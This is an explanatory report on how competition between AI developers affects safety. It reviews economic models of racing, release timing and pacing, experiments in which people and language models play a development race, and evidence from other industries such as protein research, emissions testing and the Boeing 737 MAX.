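All these models assume that precautions put a team at a disadvantage in the race. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. Customers will not pay for a program that ignores instructions or deletes files. If a better product makes up for a quarter of what a team loses by taking precautions, the team's score becomes *c* − 0.75*s*. In the two-team example where nobody knows any capabilities, both teams then choose full safety instead of a safety level of 0.75.

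Competition for customers makes a disaster less likely only if the precautions that improve the product also prevent disasters. Training a model to follow instructions helps sales, whereas spending a month searching for rare and dangerous behaviour may only delay the launch. Competition would then encourage the first kind of work while pushing companies to cut back on the second. A company could look increasingly safe to its customers while neglecting risks they never see.

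Safety research also takes time, as well as money and staff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time to study the safety of AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. A company that doubled its safety budget could still run out of time if the work has to be done in sequence. The article also argues that risk evaluations lose much of their value if a company can't hold back when the results are bad.

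Liability changes the incentives more directly, by making a company pay for harm to others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies deciding when to deploy AGI, where a catastrophe hurts all of them whoever causes it. Because a company suffers the same loss whether it or a rival causes the catastrophe, even the prospect of a worse one doesn't deter it from deploying first. A penalty that falls only on the company responsible gives it a reason to hold back, since it would not pay if a rival caused the catastrophe.

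The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can also include a penalty for causing a disaster. If the penalty is *L* times the value of winning, teams that have an enmity of 1 and know neither their own capability nor their rivals' choose a safety level of *μ*/*n* + *L*/(1 + *L*), up to a limit of 1. With *μ* = 1.5, two teams take full precautions once the penalty reaches a third of the value of winning, but five teams do so only once it reaches about 2.3 times that value.

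A penalty larger than a company's assets may not be credible, because the company couldn't pay it, and no court could collect it after a disaster that ended civilisation. Companies may also worry more about falling behind than about a lawsuit that may never come. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that industry leaders describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms. Compulsory insurance could make a company pay for some of the risk in advance, if the insurer could tell careful companies from careless ones and charged the careful ones less.

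## Models of release timing and of firms slowing down together

Three economic models from 2026 cover whether a company releases a finished AI model at once or tests it first, and whether a company in the lead slows down. Their conclusions about voluntary restraint differ, largely because they make different assumptions about how much firms can observe and respond to each other's moves.

### Releasing now or testing first

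*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical firms over two periods. Each has an AI product that may be unsafe. A safe product earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for part of the damage. A firm can release its product in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it then and release it in the second. If a product released early turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it after one period. If only one firm releases early and its product is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

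Suppose the whole market earns a profit of 100 per period, each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the liability for an unsafe product is 450. A firm that releases alone in the first period can expect 80 in profit and 90 in liability, so it loses 10 in that period on average. Two firms that release together split both the profit and the liability. Suppose also that tests catch every unsafe product, that an early firm later keeps 60% of the market, and that the two products' risks have a correlation of 0.5. The expected payoffs over both periods, with A's first, are:

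| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 44, 44 | 36.8, 41.2 |
| A releases now | 41.2, 36.8 | 39, 39 |

Both firms do best if both test. But if A expects B to release now, A gets a payoff of 39 by releasing and only 36.8 by testing, so it releases too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. The game is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both firms test and a worse one in which both release. A will test only if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to test.

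A bigger head start removes the good equilibrium, in which both firms test. If an early firm keeps 65% of the market, it gets 44.8 by releasing alone, more than the 44 it gets when both test. Each firm then does better by releasing early regardless of what the other does, so the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma and both firms end up with 39.

Similar technologies can have the same effect. A head start is valuable only if both products are safe, because a firm whose rival fails the tests gets the whole market anyway. Both products would be safe 64% of the time if their risks were independent, and 72% of the time if the risks had a correlation of 0.5. Keeping 65% of the market instead of half is worth 15, so the expected gain from the head start is 9.6 with independent risks and 10.8 with correlated ones. Only the gain with correlated risks exceeds the loss of 10 from releasing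 early. Choi and colleagues think AI products share risks because developers build most of them from a small set of underlying models.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Shared risks can also lead firms to delay release. If both products are certain to be safe or unsafe together, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching its rival's release. Suppose they are, with a 25% chance of being unsafe, that tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products, and that the early firm again keeps 60% of the market. If both firms release now, each expects 18.8, and if both test first, each expects 12.9. But a firm that releases alone expects 7.5, while its rival waits to see what happens and expects 30. Neither firm wants to release first, so both test.

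Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because releasing early would raise the firms' combined earnings. But waiting to learn from a rival could still protect the public. When a catastrophe would do very great harm and both periods matter equally, society does best if neither firm releases in the first period.

Choi and colleagues mainly propose making firms liable for damage. The right liability is the total damage divided by one plus the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit, so if customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the damage. This aligns the firms' combined interests with society's, but they may still race each other. The researchers therefore also suggest reducing head starts, for instance by supporting open models, and encouraging more varied technologies. These two aims could conflict, since firms that built on the same open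 model would have more flaws in common.

The model's weakest assumption is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and stop the harm. This is plausible for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an AI system that people have downloaded. Lasting harm would be worse for the public, but it could also deter the firm from releasing early. In the example with the table, having to pay the liability again in the second period would wipe out any gain from an early release. The model also holds the quality of testing fixed, so it can't show whether competition leads firms to spend less on testing.

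### Two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time. A firm's capability grows by one unit a year at full speed and stays the same during a pause. Safety, which stands for research and institutions that nobody in the model controls, advances at a steady rate *g* of less than one unit a year. If a firm has capability *a* and its rival has *b*, it earns

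e^(*αa* − *βb*)

a year, where *α* is larger than *β*. Its own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by less.

The danger depends on *D*, the distance between the more capable firm and the level that safety has reached. If *D* is zero or less, there is no danger. Above zero, the hazard rate is

*λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*),

where *λ*₀ is a fixed amount and *φ* starts at zero and can grow with the gap, though never at an increasing rate. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm was ahead.

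Take a discount rate *r* of 0.10, with *α* = 0.12, *β* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5. The firms start level, exactly at the safety limit, with a profit of 1 a year each. Pacing means that both advance at half speed, in step with safety. Each firm's future profits are then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/0.06 = 16.7.

If both firms race forever at a constant hazard *h*, their profits grow faster but may end at any moment. Those profits are worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*), or 1/(0.02 + *h*), which is 25 at a hazard of 2% a year and 12.5 at 6%. The firms prefer racing at 2% and pacing at 6%.

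These values show which outcome the firms would prefer, but they may not reach it. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs that determine which outcomes are equilibria. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 4% here, firms race and can't sustain pacing. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, or 6%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At or between the cutoffs, both are equilibria.

| Hazard while racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
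|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 25.0 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 5% a year | 14.3 | 16.7 | Either |
| 6% a year | 12.5 | 16.7 | Either |
| 7% a year | 11.1 | 16.7 | Pacing |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Two years at half speed leave a firm one unit behind where it would have been. If both firms slow down, each loses about 8% of its later profits, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. Avoiding two years of danger is worth that much if the hazard is above 4% a year. A leader that slows down alone loses about 12%, so the hazard has to be above 6% a year. If a firm is level with a rival that never slows down, it can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival keeps advancing.

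A hazard of 4% a year adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. The firms in this example will race at any lower hazard, because they count only their own lost profits and discount them. Faster safety research makes them more cautious. If safety advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, they would give up little growth by pacing, and the cutoffs would fall to 0.8% and 1.2%.

Pacing also becomes harder to start once safety has fallen behind, because existing models remain dangerous during a pause. At a hazard of 5%, two evenly matched firms following the pacing strategy would stop and wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 1.8 years, and would race if it took longer.

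More danger helps the firms cooperate in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where they can keep the danger at zero for as long as both hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter any firm, because each expects the same loss whoever causes it.

The weakest assumption is that both firms know the hazard and can see exactly where safety stands. If one firm believed the hazard was 2% and the other 7%, the first would race, because it would expect at least 25 from racing whatever its rival did. Slowing down would not protect the second firm, so it might race too. Real companies disagree about the risk by much more than this.

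### Hidden models and pacing

AI companies usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a new model is released, starts to earn money and becomes visible to the rival. A firm can then secretly break an agreement and build a lead that is permanent by the time its rival notices and starts racing.

In the numerical example, how much this delay matters depends heavily on the hazard. At 4.1% a year, firms can sustain pacing only if models stay hidden for less than about ten months. At 5%, the limit is almost 11 years, and from 6% upwards they can sustain it whatever the delay. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when firms are only just willing to pace. Racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay is.

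Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as the research group METR follow it. The evaluator would need to reveal only how capable a model is, not how it works. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model is harmless until its release, so their analysis leaves out accidents inside the company.

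### The prize and the shared danger

Gan tries to estimate how much of the rush comes from competition for a prize and how much from firms ignoring harm to others. In the model, three firms go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Each firm divides its computing power among making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each firm chooses only once how much to spend on making AI more capable.

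With Gan's numbers, a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a firm's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to 55%. The other force is the hazard externality, which arises because a catastrophe would ruin all three firms but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

Gan measures both forces by how much another month of delay must reduce the hazard before a firm will accept it. Firms deciding together would accept the delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A firm deciding alone ignores two thirds of the loss, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. The chance of losing the prize raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3%.

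These are the results for the main case and for some changes to it:

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Prize depends half as much on speed | 8% | 29 | 49% |
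| Prize depends twice as much on speed | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. How much of that reduction comes from ending the contest depends on the order of the changes. Removing the prize first lowers the chance by 63 points. If each firm first counts all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize then lowers it by only 27 more points. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the reduction. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, because a firm that ignores most of the danger will take more risk for the same prize.

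The common rule in this model nearly halts capability research and adds more than four years to the takeoff period. Most of the benefit comes from that delay. A rule that delayed takeoff by only a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### How Gan's results depend on the inputs

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing firms spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how much different incentives would change the outcome if the danger were that high, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the race is.

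If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but the split between the two forces is not reliable for someone who accepts the researchers' figures.

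Doubling the full-speed takeoff to 36 months has a smaller effect. A common rule then lengthens the takeoff to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

The weakest assumption is about how much safety improves with time. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but the 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment of a different policy. If researchers learned nothing about safety from the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, and firms would not slow down even under a common rule.

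Safety gains can also make firms race harder. If every firm has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing firms raise their research share to the remaining 75% and serve no customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan uses this result to assess the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race, though its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work. Gan does not estimate how well the audits would work.

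### Transparency, pledges and the number of firms

In Gan's model, complete and immediate openness ends the race because no firm can get ahead and because each firm's research speeds up all the others. Each firm therefore takes into account the full danger its work adds, and the firms choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. Real openness is slower and less complete, and it may help foreign rivals that the model leaves out.

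Partial openness could even make matters worse, if Choi and colleagues are right about similar technologies. Firms that shared their methods but published late would have more similar products and would still compete for a head start. The transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend avoids this problem because it reveals each firm's progress but not its methods. It is useful because firms can react to what they see. Information about rivals sometimes increased the danger in the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but teams in those models chose their level of safety once and could not react.

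Much of the disagreement about pledges also comes from whether a model lets firms react to each other. Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, since each firm would gain by speeding up again. But in his model each firm chooses one research share and keeps it, so no firm can punish another for breaking the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can threaten to race forever if anyone breaks the agreement. This threat is enough to sustain pacing as long as both firms prefer pacing to racing and can detect cheating in time. In Choi and colleagues' model, a believable promise to test before releasing would be enough when the problem is fear of missing out, but not when releasing alone is the most profitable choice.

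One firm slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three firms in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, which the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises as a safer race that can leave every firm better off.

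The number of firms can affect whether rivals respond to a slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. In Gan's model, if one of two firms slows down slightly, the other always slows down too. With four firms, the others slow down only if the prize is more than eight times what each company would be worth without it. Otherwise, they speed up to take advantage of the first firm's slowdown. A pledge to slow down that works between two leading firms could therefore fail in an industry with more firms.

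Gan's race also speeds up with more firms, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two firms to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that extra firms add danger only by changing the pace, but the total risk also rises in his calculations when each firm brings its own danger. Polborn found the opposite in a model where the least careful product determines the outcome for everyone. The other two models of 2026 can't settle this, because neither has more than two competitors. Choi and colleagues do consider a monopolist, which in the example with the table would test first because testing raises its expected profit from 70 to 80.

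A government that wants to enforce restraint also has to choose the right rule. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* analyzes a market in which AI models improve with development time and firms release them too early. A compulsory waiting period lowers the quality of released models in this market, because firms compete to announce first and the announcement fixes a model's quality before the wait begins. A minimum quality standard works better because a firm can't meet it by announcing an unfinished model.

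## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

Two experiments from 2026, one with people and one with AI models, tested how players respond to a rival in an artificial development race. Both adapted the race that Han, Pereira and colleagues introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019).

### The rules of the race

In each round, a company chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Safe costs 1 point and moves the company forward one step. Unsafe costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. Each round, the two companies also divide 4 points of revenue in proportion to their speed. This gives the following payoffs per round, with A's first:

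| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Playing Unsafe earns a company 1.4 points more than playing Safe, whatever its rival does. In the experiments, the race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the average length is nine rounds. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and companies that tie share them. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is a preset maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe.

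Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and the race lasts nine rounds. B plays Unsafe in the first round, and after that both companies play Safe. B finishes with 9.5 steps to A's 9, earning 10.4 points from the rounds and 100 for winning. It has a 6.7% chance of losing all its points, so it can expect 103, while A gets 8.6. But if A responds by playing Unsafe once, in the second round, they tie and each can expect 56 points, less than the 59 each would get if both always played Safe. B therefore gains from its first move only if A doesn't respond in kind. Playing Unsafe in every round against a Safe rival would bring B only 48.6 points, so at this level of risk the temptation is to play Unsafe once rather than throughout.

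In Han and colleagues' original model, the race ends when a company completes a fixed number of steps. Some players always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others start Safe and then repeat their rival's last move. Players tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more.

When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, the results depend on the speed of Unsafe development, *s*, and the risk of a setback, *p*. Two Unsafe companies finish *s* times as fast as two Safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so they are worse off if *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1. Safe play spreads by imitation only if it also earns more than Unsafe play against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals. A Safe company gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe company gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an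 Unsafe one. Unsafe play therefore earns three times as much before counting speed and risk, so Safe play spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is below 1.

With *s* at 1.5, these limits correspond to risks of 33% and 78%. Between these two levels, players end up choosing Unsafe, although they would all earn more if everyone chose Safe. Adding companies widens this range, because a single Unsafe company can take the prize from all the others. Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider Unsafe play the better outcome and warn that regulation could do harm. But they count only the players' earnings, so their warning is not an argument against rules that protect the public.

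### How people played

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were from South Africa. Each played a company in a "technological race" against one other person. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The prize for winning was worth £2.

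People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were not. The researchers added the 10% group later, and the difference between it and the other two groups is not statistically significant after controls for personal characteristics. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

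A rival's last move had a clearer effect. If the rival had just played Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to about 65% to 70%. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, a difference just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

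The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by 26%, a barely statistically significant result. After players had played Unsafe, their estimated odds of doing so again rose with a larger lead, and across all situations there is no clear effect. Playing Unsafe is also how players get ahead, which could hide a real effect.

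The rules also encourage followers to take risks. A player too far behind to win gains 1.4 points a round from Unsafe at no risk, whereas a leader who plays Unsafe endangers the whole prize. A player trying only to maximize points could therefore behave just like one who is afraid of losing. In some patent-race models followers drop out, but these players could not do so without losing their bonus.

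Players' attitudes to risk made almost no difference to whether they played Unsafe. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Each step up in risk changed the odds of playing Unsafe by about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If executives behave like these players, appointing more cautious ones would do little to slow a race. However, a single choice of gamble is a crude measure of caution.

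The researchers looked for the effects of rivals' moves and race position only after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm both effects.

### How AI models played

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of these models played Unsafe, alongside the human results and the predictions of an evolutionary model. The evolutionary model includes Han and colleagues' three strategies and a fourth, which plays Unsafe first and then copies the rival. The human figures leave out the first round.

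| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. Opus 5 came closest to the sharp change that the evolutionary model predicts, playing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

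People's play varied much more than that of any single AI model. The researchers grouped the first five rounds of 760 human and AI players into eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them. Every Opus 5 player and 93% of the Sonnet 5 players fit two patterns, each of which begins with both companies playing Safe. GPT-5 nano mostly stayed Safe throughout, while the Gemini models usually started by playing Unsafe.

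GPT-5.4 nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its strategy was different, and more than half of its games fit none of the common patterns. The researchers also measured which facts about the race best predicted each player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Sonnet 5 and only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. The gap between the companies was the strongest predictor for GPT-5 nano, and the level of risk was the strongest for two of the Gemini models.

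A model's instructions could affect its play more than anything in the race. The researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised Unsafe play by 51 percentage points for GPT-5 nano and 98 points for GPT-5.4 nano.

In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as companies were added. The results can't isolate the effect of extra competitors, because adding companies also changed the payoffs by splitting the same 4 points among more of them. If every company plays Safe, each earns 0.33 points a round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five.

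It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Because the models' understanding is uncertain and their play varied so little, they are poor substitutes for people in research on racing.

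### What changes when a rival is present

Every player in these races had a rival, so neither study can show how people would have behaved without one. Experiments on other topics have compared people with and without rivals. They measure how much people check before committing themselves, which is closer to pre-release testing than a choice between two buttons marked Safe and Unsafe.

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) asked 260 students to guess which of two colours was more common on a grid of 25 hidden tiles. They could uncover one tile a second. Students gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one, but in the competitive version they scored nothing if a rival had already guessed correctly. Competition led them to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and lowered their chance of being right by 7 percentage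 points.

In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could also beat the rival by working faster. They again checked fewer tiles but showed no sign of working faster. The rival in both versions was a recording of someone who had played without competition, so two live players might have pushed each other to check even less.

In *Decisions from experience*, Frey (2020) studied 277 people who could sample the payoffs of two options before choosing one. When people competed with a rival, the first to stop sampling chose an option, and the other had to take what was left. Competition cut the average number of samples from about 14 to 4. *Rivals in the dark*, an earlier paper by Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, found a larger drop in this kind of game, from a median of 18 samples to 1.

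Some of Frey's options had rare but extreme outcomes, which made a longer search more valuable, but people under competition sampled just as little in those cases. If a very bad outcome has a 10% chance of coming up on each draw from one option, someone who takes 14 samples, seven from each option, has a 52% chance of seeing it, while someone who takes four, two from each, has a 19% chance. A company that cuts its tests short could miss rare and dangerous behaviour in the same way. Frey adds that a short search may still be efficient for the players, because sampling took more time when they had a rival. For a company, the same calculation would leave out harm to other people.

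### Applying the results to companies

Players in the development race had little money at stake. An extra Unsafe move earned less than three pence, and the worst setback cost a player a small bonus. People might be more careful with billions of dollars at stake, or they might try harder to win. Managers, lawyers and safety staff also take part in a company's decisions, and unlike the players, companies can negotiate with each other.

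Recklessness in the experiment also put only the reckless player's own earnings at risk. In a real race, one company's recklessness could cause a catastrophe that harms careful companies too. Because caution would protect companies less than it protected the players, companies could be more reckless, unless concern for other people holds them back.

Most importantly, the players knew that Unsafe development was 50% faster, whereas AI companies may gain much less by skipping tests. If a company spends three weeks of a 26-week development cycle on testing, dropping the tests makes it only 13% faster. In Han and colleagues' model, though, even a 13% advantage means that players end up Unsafe, and earn less than if all were Safe, at any risk from 12% to 71%. The range stays wide because the faster company in the model takes the whole prize however small its lead, whereas AI companies now share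 the market.

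## Competition and safety in aviation, cars, medicines and social media

Other industries have decades of records on how firms behave when they face close rivals. Few of these records isolate the effect of competition, because firms with many rivals usually differ in other ways from firms with few. The best statistical evidence is on scientists racing to publish and garages that test cars for pollution.

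### Races to publish protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams rarely know how far their rivals have got. Each structure goes into a public database along with measures of how well it fits the experimental data, so its quality can be measured objectively. Hill and Stein used facts known before each project began to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They ranked the projects by this prediction and compared those near the top with those near the bottom.

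Teams on the most promising projects were 60% more likely to be racing another team. They finished about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

The main doubt is whether promising proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map many proteins rather than to publish first. These groups also did lower-quality work on promising proteins, but the drop was smaller, which leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations that competition could explain. In a separate survey, scientists who imagined a very competitive project said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

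Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their work was not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that this is because being in an actual race is a poor measure of how much competition a team feared. But a poor measure should also have blurred the difference in speed, which is clear. The evidence that competition makes scientists hurry is therefore stronger than the evidence that hurrying lowers quality.

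Later teams usually made up for a poor structure by repeating the experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The harm was expensive but reversible, whereas harm from a dangerous AI model may be permanent.

### Garages that test cars for pollution

New York drivers must have their cars' emissions tested, and private garages do the testing at a price the state sets. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. On average 93% of cars passed, and each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised that figure by less than 0.1 percentage points, or about one more pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

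The researchers never saw anyone cheat, so garages with more garages nearby may have tested cleaner cars. But the researchers adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and three other findings also suggest cheating. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Almost all of the increase came from cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to fake. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

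The effect may be small because most garages in New York already had plenty of competition. In Chile, about half of the local inspection markets had only one firm, and the government added a competitor in 13 markets. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that the existing firms then passed about 95% of older cars on the smog test instead of 90%, which halved the rejection rate. Pass rates had begun to rise at least six months before the new firm opened. The first competitor had the largest effect and later ones added little, much as in Polborn's model, where the danger is greatest with two companies.

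Two inspection firms would both be better off staying honest, because they share the same drivers whether both cheat or neither does, and a firm that cheats can lose its licence. Both cheated anyway, which suggests that companies can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them both.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in the Chilean markets where a new vehicle inspection firm opened. The government had added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing, which may account for part of the increase. Road accidents did not measurably rise, although firms also became more lenient about brakes and other safety checks. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers repair faults that endanger them even if the car has passed inspection. Drivers have much less reason to repair an exhaust that mainly harms other people.

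### Airlines and nuclear plants under financial pressure

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. The link was strongest for smaller airlines, and the largest ones showed no clear effect. But Rose measured profit rather than competition, and profit also depends on other factors, such as fuel prices. Accident rates did not rise after the US government opened the industry to competition in 1978.

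Later studies of airlines reached different conclusions. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, measured competition directly and found that between 1995 and 2018 passengers in accidents fared better when the industry was less competitive. Airlines were merging in those years while technology was making flying safer, so the two effects are hard to separate. According to Brigham Young University, its researcher Peter Madsen found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. If so, the riskiest airlines may be those close to their profit targets rather than those in deep financial trouble.

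Competition may even have improved safety at nuclear power plants. About half of US reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sell electricity in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the two groups and found that safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. A likely reason is that a reactor in a competitive market earns nothing while it is shut down. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, by Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai, reanalysed emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman has disputed their criticisms, but neither side found that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

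### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus sell most of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, which put more efficient engines on its most popular jet. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

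The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. False readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had been under tremendous financial pressure to compete with the A320neo. In one example from the committee's report, cited by the aviation news site AirInsight, Boeing cut the hours set aside for testing cockpit systems. Competition also influenced what Boeing promised airlines, which save money if their pilots can switch to a new model without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required that training, which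 gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software.

The committee's majority staff, who wrote the report, did not blame competition alone. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment among the other causes. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, with a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. Boeing employees did some of the certification work for the FAA. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air jet.

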